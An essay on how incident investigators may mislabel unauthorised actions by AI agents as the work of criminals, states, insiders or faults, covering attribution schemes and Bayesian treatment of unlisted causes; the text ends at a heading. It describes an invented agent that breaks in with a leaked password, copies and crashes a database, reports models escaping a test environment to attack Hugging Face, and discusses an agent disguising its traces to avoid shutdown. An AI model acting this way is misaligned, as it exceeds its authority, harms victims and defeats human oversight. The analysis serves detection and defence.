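# How familiar explanations can hide unauthorised activity by AI systems

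## How defenders explain an incident nobody claims

Nobody claims responsibility for most computer intrusions, data thefts and unexplained outages, so investigators have to work out the cause from the damage and the traces left in the victim's logs. They usually attribute the incident to criminals, a hostile state, an insider or a software fault. Each of these can serve as a default explanation, meaning a familiar cause that investigators assign before the evidence singles it out. Unauthorised activity by an AI system is now another possible cause, because some AI systems can log in to services, write code and run for hours without supervision.

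The claim to test is that investigators would attribute such activity to a familiar cause and never consider the AI. Schnader (2019) raised a related worry in *Mal-Who?*, a US law journal article about autonomous entities that would exist only in cyberspace and that the law could not attribute. He was concerned with legal responsibility, while the claim here is about the earlier step of whether anyone thinks of the possibility at all.

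### From alert to label

The following case is invented, and nobody in it knows the full story. A market-research firm asks an AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write) to compile freight prices. The agent comes across a password that a freight company's contractor left in public code. It logs in, copies the freight company's customer database to a cloud server that the research firm rents, and sends so many queries that the database crashes. Nobody at the research firm told the agent to break in anywhere, and nobody there notices that it did.

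At the freight company, the case begins with an alert early on a Sunday. Large organisations can receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day, so the current US guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recommends software that filters them down to a number people can read. The alert that gets through the filter already has a label, "compromised credentials, possible data theft", which somebody at a security vendor chose months earlier for a pattern that thieves tend to leave. The guidance also recommends supplying such tools with threat intelligence, which is records of known attackers and their methods. This helps catch known attackers sooner, but it also means that the software starts comparing the incident with known culprits before any person has looked at it.

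A duty analyst then triages the alert. She checks that it is real, judges how urgent it is and assigns it a type. Nelson and colleagues give data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service (flooding a service until it stops responding) as examples. She picks account takeover, which describes what happened to the account but also assumes that somebody took it over. The crash goes to the database team. Servers can crash for many reasons, including human error, as the US standards agency NIST noted in its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. The team closes its ticket with the word "overload". The two events have the same cause but are now recorded separately, and only the account takeover label suggests foul play.

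The analyst stops the copying within twenty minutes by disabling the account and blocking the outside address. During root-cause analysis on Monday, investigators trace the incident to the contractor's password. Nelson and colleagues advise investigators at this stage to reconstruct the sequence of events, look for underlying causes and try to determine which threat actors took part. The incident lead can fix the underlying cause, but all he has on the actor is an address at a cloud provider. He writes "external attacker, probably criminal". This is the first label, the explanation that the victim or the first investigators give to an incident. It goes to the directors and the insurer, who will probably take it for a finding. But the lead has seen no evidence that distinguishes a thief from the agent, and he has not looked for any.

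### Which machine, which operator, which sponsor

Defenders who try to attribute an incident have to work out which machine, operator and sponsor were behind it. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin uses an invented case to show why these are separate questions. An attack on a US Defense Department computer arrives from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, is 84 and innocent. A man named George, at a keyboard in Greece, routed it through her machine. George is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is friends with a Russian security-service officer.

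Finding the machine is mostly technical work. In Lin's story, investigators read Karen's network address from the logs, compel her internet provider to name the subscriber, search her computer and find malware that contacts an address in Greece. The trail may also end early, for instance because the provider has deleted its records. Finding the operator takes other kinds of evidence, since anyone could have been using the machine. In the story, George had asked about the target's security on a private forum eight days before the attack. The sponsor could arguably be Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and Lin argues that the choice depends on legal and political judgement as well as on facts.

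The same three questions can be asked about the freight case. The machine is a rented server, which the cloud provider could trace to a customer. Lin describes the operator as "a specific human being pressing the keys", and here no such person exists. (A journal version of the paper, also titled *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, has "often a human being", which leaves some room for a non-human operator.) The sponsor would have to be the research firm, which rented the server but ordered no break-in. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) recasts the three questions for cyber operations that a state's AI initiates: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. In the freight case somebody deployed the agent but nobody commanded the intrusion, so an investigator who insists on finding a commander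 will wrongly name someone who gave no such order.

Most victims never get as far as identifying the attacker, often for sensible reasons. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses, about 612,000, had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Most of these were phishing (fraudulent emails and websites), and some firms said they looked into a message and then did nothing more. According to SecureWorld's *UK Survey Shows Gap Between Perceived Security, Operational Resilience*, 81% of affected businesses told their directors and 62% kept an internal record, while fewer reported to outsiders. In its 2012 guide, NIST told incident handlers to stay focused on containment and recovery because identifying the attacking computer can be "time-consuming and futile". It added that many organisations need no digital forensics for most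 incidents. NIST has since replaced that guide, but the reasoning still holds for a victim with a business to run, since changing the password works equally well whether the intruder is a thief or an AI agent.

Governments have more resources but still seldom name a culprit. A background paper from the think tank ORF America describes public attributions as "few and far between".

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an AI agent causes an incident, the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the language model. The victim has the traffic, the accounts and the damage. The company has logs of every session, each tied to a customer account, but no efficient way to tell which session did the harm. Chocron and colleagues grant that investigators can connect the two sets of evidence in a single case, using platform records,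 payment trails and legal process, but not as fast as agents may produce incidents. Defenders also lose more by ending an investigation early than they would with a thief, because the research firm would presumably switch off its agent if someone told it about the incident.

In an old incident file, "probably criminal" may be little more than a placeholder if the inquiry closed after containment. The label may still be correct, but it is not evidence that anyone considered an AI and ruled it out.

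### The four default explanations

**Criminals** are the natural suspects when someone could profit from an incident, as with a ransom note, a fraudulent payment request, stolen passwords or a copied customer list. An attack that took patience and preparation may still be the work of criminals. One large travel company told the UK government's interviewers that it nearly lost half a million pounds to a telephone fraud, which it believed followed twelve months of research on a single employee. Defenders also tend to blame criminals when an outsider evidently got in but they find no evidence of anything more specific, as at the freight company.

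Defenders suspect a hostile state because of the choice of target and an accumulation of small clues. Lin gives the example of the security firm Mandiant, which in 2013 tied a long espionage campaign to a unit of the Chinese army. Much of the traffic came from address blocks in Shanghai, most of the remote sessions used a simplified-Chinese keyboard setting, and the victims' industries matched those that China had identified as strategic. Mandiant acknowledged a far-fetched alternative, but it too was a group of people, some other well-funded secret organisation of Chinese speakers working next door to the army unit.

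Defenders think of an **insider** when the logs show a legitimate login. Lin describes an employee, Bill, whose spreadsheet vanishes. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it. Susan may be lying or may have forgotten, somebody may have tricked her, or an intruder may have used her machine. Defenders can't tell which from the login alone, but it makes Susan the first suspect.

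A **software fault** is the usual explanation for a crash, a frozen screen or a wrong output when nobody seems to gain from it. According to Lin, attribution normally begins only after investigators have concluded that somebody meant harm. If they settle on a bug or a mistyped command, they never start looking for someone behind the incident, which sets this explanation apart from the other three.

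The agent in the freight case left signs of at least three of these explanations: a valid login, a copied customer list and a crashed server. The explanation chosen may depend on who opens the ticket. The defaults are still reasonable because they have worked well, and an investigator who started every case without them would finish very few cases.

### What counts as rogue AI activity

Rogue AI activity means actions by an AI system that its developer or operator did not authorise and that no human directed. "Operator" here means whoever deploys the AI system, in this case the research firm. The word can also refer to whoever carries out an intrusion, which in this case is the agent. The distinction doesn't arise with a human intruder, who operates the tools and also carries out the intrusion.

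The definition does not require malice. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorised scope. The freight agent did this, and commentators have described two OpenAI models in roughly the same way. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reported that the models left a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A commentary on that case, In Business Phoenix's *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?*, objects to the word "rogue", arguing that the agent obeyed a flawed objective and that people had set its permissions and reduced its safeguards. This seems right about blame, but an agent can follow its objective exactly and still do things that nobody authorised. An investigator who looks for a thief will then be looking in the wrong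 place, whoever is to blame.

A human-directed AI attack is one in which a person or group uses an AI system as a tool. Chocron and colleagues cite two examples. In the first, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. If the suspicion is correct, "hostile state" is the right label for that attack, however much of the work the AI did. In the second, a lone operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, also treats misuse as a human threat actor using a tool, and excludes it from its scope.

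Some cases are hard to classify. If an attacker plants an instruction on a web page and an agent follows it and leaks data, a human directed the leak, even though he didn't own the agent. A price-checking agent that swamps a website because its owner set the checking rate too high is closer to a software fault. A harder case comes from Axios' *The Big One* (2026), where Paul Nakasone, former head of the US National Security Agency, imagines a state that breaks into food or water systems, loses control of its AI agent there and accidentally causes an outage. People directed the break-in but not the outage, so it seems best to apply the definition to individual actions rather than to whole incidents.

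### Three ways to miss it

The hypothesis set consists of the explanations an investigator actually considers. A rogue AI can be missing from that set, or from the conclusion, in three ways. A case closed with the finding "criminals" is consistent with all three.

**The AI is never listed.** At the freight company, the possibility of rogue AI did not occur to anyone. Professional habit is part of the reason. In a 2017 talk reported by The CyberWire, Thomas Rid, who studies attribution, urged investigators to remember that they face "a human adversary" who adapts to them. It was good advice at the time. Victims who fill in the UK survey can report unauthorised access by staff or by "people outside organisation", or they can tick "other". Bollinger and colleagues repeat an old lesson from CIA training material, that analysts perceive what they expect to perceive and discard what does not fit.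 New evidence does not strengthen an unlisted explanation, because nobody checks whether the evidence fits it.

**The AI is listed only as a person's tool.** Suppose the freight company's investigator notices that the queries came faster than anyone could type and concludes that the criminals used AI. Jud Dressler of the cyber insurer Resilience expressed a general version of this view when he told CTV News, of AI-aided attacks, that "it's still kind of being run by the human". He may well have been right about the attacks he had seen. But if the AI was acting on its own, further signs of AI use won't correct the investigator's mistake, because more speed or more machine-written code only makes the criminals look better equipped. The investigator would need evidence of whether a person directed the AI, such as whether anyone chose the target or stood to gain from the data, and has little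 reason to look for it after already assuming that someone did.

**The AI is listed and dismissed as too improbable.** This can be good reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, a rare cause can stay improbable even when the evidence fits it, and an explanation that has been listed can be reconsidered if better evidence turns up. Whether the dismissal is sound depends on which possibility the investigator has in mind. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, an expert named Jánošík judged that we are "far from" a standalone AI that does its own thing without a human giving it a purpose. That could be true and still have no bearing on the freight case, where a human gave the agent a purpose and the agent committed a burglary that the human hadn't asked for. Such judgements also go out of date. On 23 June 2026 Bollinger and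 colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world incident against which to test their detection methods, and the attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks later.

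## Why the usual lists of suspects leave out an AI acting on its own

An investigator who suspects an AI agent still has to record that suspicion, and many incident forms have a fixed list of actors to choose from. The list can also influence what investigators suspect, because those who are unsure may pick the closest option. Most of the schemes in common use date from before rogue AI activity was a practical possibility, and hardly any have an entry for it, though none rules it out.

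### The actor field in VERIS

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on more than 31,000 incidents, uses a scheme called VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing). A VERIS record covers who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how those assets were harmed. The actor is External, Internal or Partner. The actor need not be human, since External includes God, "Mother Nature" and random chance as well as criminal groups, lone hackers, former employees and governments. The actor need not be malicious either, since the VERIS documentation page *Threat Actors* (2014) defines actors as "entities that cause or contribute to an incident" and allows for unintentional acts.

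The agent that copied the freight company's customer database would therefore count as an external actor. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) lists fourteen varieties of external actor, including competitor, nation-state, organised crime and an employee's relative. Even someone who knew the whole story would have to choose "other" to be accurate. The agent is not a person, so "unaffiliated person(s)" doesn't fit, and "force majeure" covers nature and chance, whereas the agent was carrying out a task.

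The list of motives does not fit much better. Grudge, ideology and fear are plainly wrong, and "not applicable" is for unintentional acts, so choosing it would group a break-in with misdirected emails. "Convenience" comes close, since the agent used the leaked password as a quick way to get the prices.

If the agent had belonged to the freight company, the choice would be harder still. In VERIS, internal actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff, sorted by jobs such as cashier, security guard and system administrator. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) advises companies to treat each AI agent as a privileged insider, which would point to the Internal category. In practice, the investigator would probably name the administrator who set the agent up and record an error. If the agent belonged to a supplier, the category would be Partner,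 but Verizon counts a partner as the actor only if the partner initiated the incident. It's unclear whether a supplier initiates something that its agent does unasked.

The choice between "other" and "unknown" also affects the statistics. Verizon includes "other" in its percentages because the answer was known but not on the list, and drops "unknown" from the sample as unmeasured. In the 2026 report, external actors were behind 88% of 22,345 breaches, or about 19,700, but the breakdown by variety of actor covers only 16,491. Most of the missing 3,000 or so were presumably ordinary crimes that nobody traced, but an AI agent that nobody recognised would be either among them or, more likely, counted under organised crime.

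The 2026 report did not add an AI category. Its three definitions match those on Verizon's earlier page, *VERIS Actors*, almost word for word. The front page of the VERIS code repository describes version 1.3.2 as mainly an update to a few list entries and does not mention AI. The maintainers keep the detailed lists in a separate file that may change more often, so a new variety could appear there without much notice.

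### The empty corner of the Diamond Model

Analysts often use the Diamond Model to understand intrusions. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) proposed drawing each step of an intrusion as a diamond with four corners. An adversary uses a capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. In the freight case, the victim is obvious and the infrastructure is the rented cloud server, but it is unclear whether the agent should be placed in the adversary corner or the capability corner.

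Caltagirone and colleagues define capability to include everything from guessing passwords by hand to "the most sophisticated automated techniques". They define the adversary's operator as the "person(s) conducting the intrusion activity", and distinguish the operator from the adversary's customer, who stands to benefit. An analyst who followed these definitions would put the agent under capability and, having traced the server, the research firm under customer. Each entry would be defensible, but the finished diamond would look like commercial espionage, and the research firm would be accused of ordering an intrusion it did not order.

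Until someone traces the server, the adversary corner would be blank. That would not alarm anybody, since Caltagirone and colleagues expect it to be empty for most events, at least at the time of discovery. To the model's credit, they treat a blank as a gap in knowledge that should prompt further investigation. They also attach a confidence value to every entry, so an analyst can write "criminal group" and mark it as a weak guess.

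Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, not a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Investigators reduce uncertainty at several levels, from the technical details up to who was responsible and why. An investigator who thinks this way can allow for the possibility that an AI was responsible without accusing one. But a confidence value only records how sure she is of the suspect she named. If she marks "criminal group" as a weak guess, a colleague reading the file can't tell whether she had another criminal group in mind, a state, or nothing in particular.

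The Diamond Model would be easy to fix. It is deliberately generic and designed for users to add features, so a team could start recording whether the operator was a person or an AI without waiting for a new edition.

### Groups, clusters and cause codes

ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the techniques that intruders use, along with the named groups and the software seen using them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes ATT&CK's focus as how external adversaries compromise and operate within networks. The freight agent's individual steps would be easy to classify, because logging in with someone else's password and copying data to a cloud server are both old techniques. The agent itself would be harder to classify, because a group entry depends on activity that researchers have tracked under a common name, and a single theft gives them little to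 track. The agent would more likely be listed as software, as something that an intruder uses.

According to Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that the ATT&CK catalogue had no technique identifiers for the behaviour that sets the most capable AI-using attackers apart, such as an AI deciding during an intrusion where to go next. Anthropic's remedy was a tool that maps AI misuse onto ATT&CK. It helps with human-directed AI attacks, but Anthropic assigns the risk score to the actor who used the AI, so the tool still leaves out an AI with no such actor behind it.

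Sophos, a security company, has published a classification of AI threats for quickly labelling incoming incidents. It has two main branches, malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. Even in the most autonomous kind of malicious use, a human sets the goal. The other branch includes "agent-initiated compromise", which means that a coding agent installs a poisoned software package in the course of its work. The freight case fits neither branch, because nobody used the agent maliciously or attacked it. Sophos says the classification is unfinished and gives autonomous reconnaissance as an example of what might need adding.

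Security vendors also name clusters of activity that share tools, servers or targets. Many of these names include a judgement about who is responsible. Microsoft, for instance, uses names ending in "Typhoon" for groups that it links to China, and Unit 42's *Adversaries and Their Motivations Part 2* notes that the term APT (advanced persistent threat) indicates who is behind an attack and why. Mandiant's prefix UNC, for "uncategorised", is more cautious, and a rogue agent's activity could correctly be given a UNC number. But groups with UNC names are sometimes described in terms of a suspect anyway. Verizon's review of 2025, for example, calls UNC3886 a "China-nexus group". Unit 42's *Adversaries and Their Motivations Part 3* has a leftover class, "Cyber Mischief", for malicious actors who fit no other motive, and this class could be used for a rogue agent.

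Analysts normally cluster incidents by similarity, but AI agents also create a distinct risk that this practice could lead them to infer a gang that does not exist. Suppose two unconnected firms run agents built on the same model, and both agents take unauthorised actions against other organisations. The traces at the two victims might look alike because the same model chose the steps.

An outage may never be classified under any of these schemes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has long sorted telecom outages into system failures, human errors, natural phenomena and malicious actions. The freight company's crashed database would count as a system failure. If the company's own agent had deleted the database, the outage would probably count as human error, with the blame on whoever granted the permissions. It would count as a malicious action only if somebody had meant harm.

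Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* is the clear exception. It describes an update to Cisco's AI security framework that adds a category called "Agent Autonomy Failures". The update separates agents that drifted on their own from those pushed by something else, on the grounds that the difference matters for attribution and calls for different controls. This distinction is right, but it will mostly help organisations that already know an agent was involved. The freight company's analyst, looking at a stolen password and a copied database, would have no reason to open a framework about AI.

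### Why the lists have this gap

The gap exists partly because VERIS's lists and the Diamond Model are more than a decade old. But Sophos's 2026 classification is specifically about AI, and it still has no category for an agent that nobody misused. Several other explanations are possible, some better than others.

One reason is that the categories assume human motives. Casey (2015), in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, a white paper for the chipmaker Intel, states that "threat agents are human" and that defenders need to know which human drives are involved. He lists ten motivations, such as disgruntlement, notoriety and personal financial gain. Knowing the motive helps defenders decide what to guard. If thieves want money, for example, they will look for assets they can quickly turn into cash. The lists do allow some exceptions, since Casey's includes "accidental"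 and "unpredictable" and VERIS accepts acts of God. But they have no category between human motives and accidents for something that pursues a goal by deliberate steps and has no grudge, employer or financial motive. An investigator can describe an AI agent's goal only if she knows what task it was given, and nobody at the victim organisation knows that.

Another explanation is that investigators want someone to punish. Casey writes that they must identify the individuals or organisations responsible, partly to help the police. "The autonomous adversary", an appendix to Verizon's report written by US Secret Service staff, shows a similar focus on culprits. It describes AI systems that operate without human fatigue or skill limits, then moves on to unskilled criminals who launch attacks with a few queries, and ends with the pursuit of cybercriminals. That focus is understandable in an agency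 whose job is to catch people, but the desire to punish seems weak as a general explanation, because most victims never try to have anyone punished and still write "criminals". Searching for a culprit could even help, since an officer who wanted to charge whoever rented the cloud server would arrive at the research firm, where the agent's logs are.

The habit of treating software as a tool probably matters more. Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, its name for the suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code for espionage, set the pattern for cases involving AI. In Sophos' summary, the AI made the tactical decisions while a human set the strategy, so the culprit was the state group, with the AI as its instrument.

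That was a sensible reading of the case, but not every list follows the convention behind it. A 2012 list of threat agents from the Open Web Application Security Project, which Shostack (2014) reprints, included viruses, worms, trojans and logic bombs as agents in their own right. That software spread without picking its targets, though, and when a target does look chosen, people tend to assume that a person chose it.

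The tool convention also affects which cases researchers collect. For its 2026 report, Verizon worked with Anthropic on data about 793 threat actors, all of whom Anthropic had acted against for breaking its usage policy. Researchers can learn a lot from such data about people who misuse AI, but it is much less likely to include the research firm, whose staff only asked for freight prices.

Investigators also draw their suspects from past cases. OASIS's *STIX v1.2.1 Part 7 Threat Actor*, part of a standard format for exchanging threat information, describes malicious actors by their "presumed intent and historically observed behavior". An actor with no history is hard to describe in those terms. Verizon's analysts likewise look to common explanations rather than rare ones, and they add that a unique finding is more likely to be a data collection problem than a discovery.

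Drawing suspects from past cases is a sound habit, but it carries past mistakes forward. If investigators file an agent's break-in under organised crime, the next investigator has one more precedent for organised crime and still none for agents. The records also lag behind events. The 2026 report covers incidents up to 31 October 2025, so nothing an AI agent did in 2026 could have influenced its categories.

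Victims may also avoid blaming an AI to protect their reputations. A security chief who wrongly tells the board that an AI broke in will look more foolish than one who wrongly blames criminals. At least some professionals are sceptical of such claims. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat the account as marketing until someone independently corroborated it. But that advice concerned a developer with a product to promote, not a victim. Hugging Face had already said publicly that an autonomous agent framework was responsible, five days before OpenAI came forward. Fear of ridicule did not stop the best-known victim, then, although a freight company with no AI expertise might be more timid.

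The last explanation, that the developer or operator holds the decisive records, has the best support, though mostly from a single case. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the intrusion and had recognised an AI agent in it, but could not tell whose agent it was. SANS Internet Storm Center notes that OpenAI supplied that information. Without such records, a victim can list an AI as a possibility but can't confirm it, and a possibility that investigators can never confirm is likely to drop out of the final report. The victim also depends on a company that may not have noticed anything, or may prefer not to say.

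### An AI with a reason to stay unnoticed

The AI described so far is indifferent to what investigators think, but some AI systems might not be. If an agent understood that its goal depended on nobody switching it off, it would have a reason to avoid notice. Investigators tend to stop looking once a familiar explanation fits, so such an agent would be safest if its activity resembled whatever they see most often. Human intruders already exploit this habit when they leave clues that point to somebody else. If this argument is right, the most capable rogue agents would be the least likely to be recorded as AI, and a record that shows no AI incidents should not reassure anyone.

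The argument holds only if the same system has a reason to hide, knows roughly how investigators think, and controls its own traces well enough to act on that knowledge. Each condition is conceivable, but none follows from the fact that an agent did something unauthorised. A lack of evidence also counts in the argument's favour, so someone who accepts it without limits could see a hidden AI behind every ordinary theft.

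The usual reply is that the agents known from 2026 left obvious traces. The Hugging Face intrusion produced more than 17,000 logged events. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the signs of AI in that case as parallel execution, repeated actions, invented details in the logs and attack paths that a human would not have taken. The May 2026 flood at RubyGems, a registry of shared code, also left traces that were hard to overlook. These agents behaved like systems focused on a task, and nothing so far suggests that they were trying to pass for criminals.

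This is decent evidence about agents that had no particular reason to hide. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the known cases are only the ones that somebody noticed. A quiet agent, if there has been one, would be missing from the sample because it went unnoticed, which is also what makes it worrying. Still, the reply shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that hidden agents are common, and their absence from the records is not enough to meet it.

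An agent can also look like a criminal without trying to. SANS Internet Storm Center said the techniques used against Hugging Face were mundane, relying on exposed credentials and software flaws, and that only the autonomy was new. The incident lead mistook the freight company's agent for a criminal even though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

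## The arithmetic of a cause nobody listed

The incident lead at the freight company blamed criminals because nothing else came to mind. A more careful lead might list every explanation he can think of and calculate how likely each one is, given the evidence. If he leaves AI off his list, the calculation will still favour criminals, and the percentage he shows the directors will make that conclusion look better supported than it is.

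### Four suspects

The formula for this calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is an explanation (a hypothesis) and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior probability, which the investigator gives to H before weighing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of finding that evidence if H is true. P(H | E) is the posterior probability, which is how probable H is after weighing the evidence. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, which the investigator calculates by multiplying prior by likelihood for each explanation on the list and adding the results.

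The rule also has an odds form, which compares two explanations and does not need P(E):

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds of H₁ against H₂. The right side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under H₁ than under H₂.

Suppose the lead has connected the two tickets. His evidence is the login with the contractor's password, the copied database and the crash. None of the usual explanations makes this combination likely. A thief would probably avoid crashing the database he was copying, a state's hackers would normally be quieter, an insider would hardly need the contractor's password, and a software fault can't log in. The numbers in this example are invented.

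| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.000700 | 63% |
| State | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.000300 | 27% |
| Insider | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.000100 | 9% |
| Software fault | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0.5% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.001105 | 100% |

Criminal intrusion ends with a probability of about 63%, although it would produce this evidence only once in a thousand cases. It ranks first because it had a high prior and the other three explanations also fit the evidence poorly.

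The lead divides each product by the total of all four, so the posteriors sum to one whatever the evidence is, and no probability is left for a cause that isn't on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) point out in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that the standard method in effect gives such a cause a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Even if the lead found a file in which the agent had recorded its own instructions, he would have to treat it as evidence about criminals, states, insiders and faults.

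Ruling out suspects one by one has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If the lead rules out a state, an insider and a fault, the probability assigned to criminals rises to 100%, even if nobody has found a clue that points to them.

### Adding the AI

Suppose a colleague suggests a rogue AI, and the lead judges that the evidence would have a probability of 0.5 if that explanation were true. He gives the AI a prior of 0.001 and scales the other four priors down so that all five sum to one, which lowers the prior for criminals only from 0.70 to 0.6993. But the AI's product is 0.0005, and the other four products add up to about 0.0011, so the AI's posterior probability is 0.0005 / 0.0016, or about 31%.

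| Prior for rogue AI | Posterior for rogue AI | Posterior for criminal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 11% |

The lead could have suspected that his list was incomplete before his colleague spoke up. The total probability of the evidence was 0.0011, so if the list were complete, he should see evidence like this about once in 900 incidents. That can happen, but it is a reason to look for an explanation that would make the evidence less surprising.

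Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, worked out that an investigator can safely leave improbable theories out of the calculation only if he is certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if at least one theory on his list gives the evidence a reasonably high probability. They illustrate this with an urn of 10¹⁵ balls. Under theory A, which has a prior of about one half, all the balls are marked A except for one marked Z. Theory B is the same with B in place of A, and so on through the alphabet with ever smaller priors. Under theory Z, which has a prior of about 1 in 67 million, every ball is marked Z. Somebody then draws a Z. An investigator who has left out theory Z as too improbable will still give theory A about 50%. If he includes it, theory A falls below one in a million, because theory Z's contribution to the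 total probability of the evidence, though very small, is far larger than that of the other theories.

A low total does not prove that the list is incomplete, because any sufficiently detailed description is improbable. The exact timing of ten thousand log entries would have a tiny probability even under the true explanation. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that people typically introduce a new hypothesis when the evidence was surprising under every hypothesis they had and they could have obtained much less surprising evidence. The lead should therefore ask whether his four suspects would usually have produced different evidence, as they would in this example.

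Even then, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. All three rows of the table use the same evidence and likelihoods, with a likelihood ratio of 500 between the AI and criminals. Someone who gives the AI a prior of 1 in 10,000 can accept every other number and still reasonably blame criminals, while someone who gives it 1 in 100 should think the AI did it. The AI becomes more probable than not when its prior passes roughly 1 in 450. The two can't work out which prior is right from the evidence of the case. They would need to know how often agents do this sort of thing.

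Adding a rare cause to the list of possible explanations makes very little difference in ordinary cases. The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed this in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of his probability textbook. In his example, unlabelled boxes hold parts from eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective part in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector tests fifty parts from one box and all of them are bad. If he considers only those two kinds of machine, he will be almost certain that the box came from the eleventh, which is absurd. Jaynes then adds the possibility that a badly broken machine is making 99% defective parts, with a prior of one in a million. This hardly affects the results for normal boxes, but after eleven bad parts in a row it becomes the most probable explanation. Jaynes compares such a hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which is kept until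 it is needed.

### What "something else" predicts

A catch-all line for "something else", which many incident forms include, would make the lead's list complete by definition, but he would have trouble deciding how likely it is.

The statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard argued about this in a discussion that Savage published in 1962, reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Savage thought you could always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the evidence given this catch-all would be vague, but thought the catch-all itself would usually be very improbable. Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can answer, because a hypothesis has to be well defined before anyone can calculate what it predicts.

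If the lead gives "something else" a prior of 1%, its posterior could be anywhere from 0%, if that cause could not have produced the evidence, to 90%, if it was certain to produce it. He has no way to choose a point in that range, and every other posterior on the list depends on his choice.

Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, thought Barnard's worry was unfounded. In his view, a posterior gives the probabilities among the hypotheses suggested so far, and anyone who thinks of a new one can add it. This is a sensible way to work, but it makes the lead's 63% the probability that criminals did it given that one of the four listed causes was responsible. Barnard objected that such figures are hard to compare. If another company reports 63% from a list that includes AI, the two numbers look the same but depend on different assumptions. Egon Pearson joked that people know perfectly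 well that their probabilities are conditional, and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". This seems especially likely when the answer has to fit on one line of a report to the directors.

Savage also warned that the wording of a question can make people overlook alternatives. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, assumes that it has one, but it might turn straight into gas or soften like glass. Similarly, someone who asks "Who broke in?" assumes that the intruder was a person.

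Philosophers of science have since suggested ways to handle the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that in 1970 Abner Shimony recommended keeping it on the list as a sign of open-mindedness but not giving it a numerical prior. In 1992 John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking part of its probability and leaving the probabilities of earlier theories unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives an example from medicine. When researchers discover a new disease, doctors can take it out of the catch-all and list it as a possible cause of their patients' symptoms. Earman was not satisfied with the shaving-off account, because if each new theory takes its share from what is left, later theories get smaller and smaller priors, and a good one might start with a prior too low to compete.

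A physics paper, *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), takes a more practical approach. It assesses two proposed extensions of the standard theory of particle physics. For each piece of evidence that these could explain, it adds a separate hypothesis that some other, unspecified theory explains it. An investigator could do the same by estimating, for each clue, the probability that an unlisted cause produced it. The lead might well give different estimates for the login and the crash. These would still be guesses, but a colleague could see and dispute each one.

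None of this helps him decide how large the catch-all should be. One approach comes from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote in 2006 about "unconceived alternatives", explanations nobody has yet thought of. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day and were accepted later, so present-day scientists are probably missing some too. A security team could look at its own history in the same way. If one in fifty of its closed cases later turned out to have a cause nobody had listed, a catch-all prior far below 2% would be hard to justify. The comparison with science isn't exact, because security researchers have already thought of rogue AI. It was missing only from the freight company's list, which is easier to fix.

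### Adding a theory after the evidence is in

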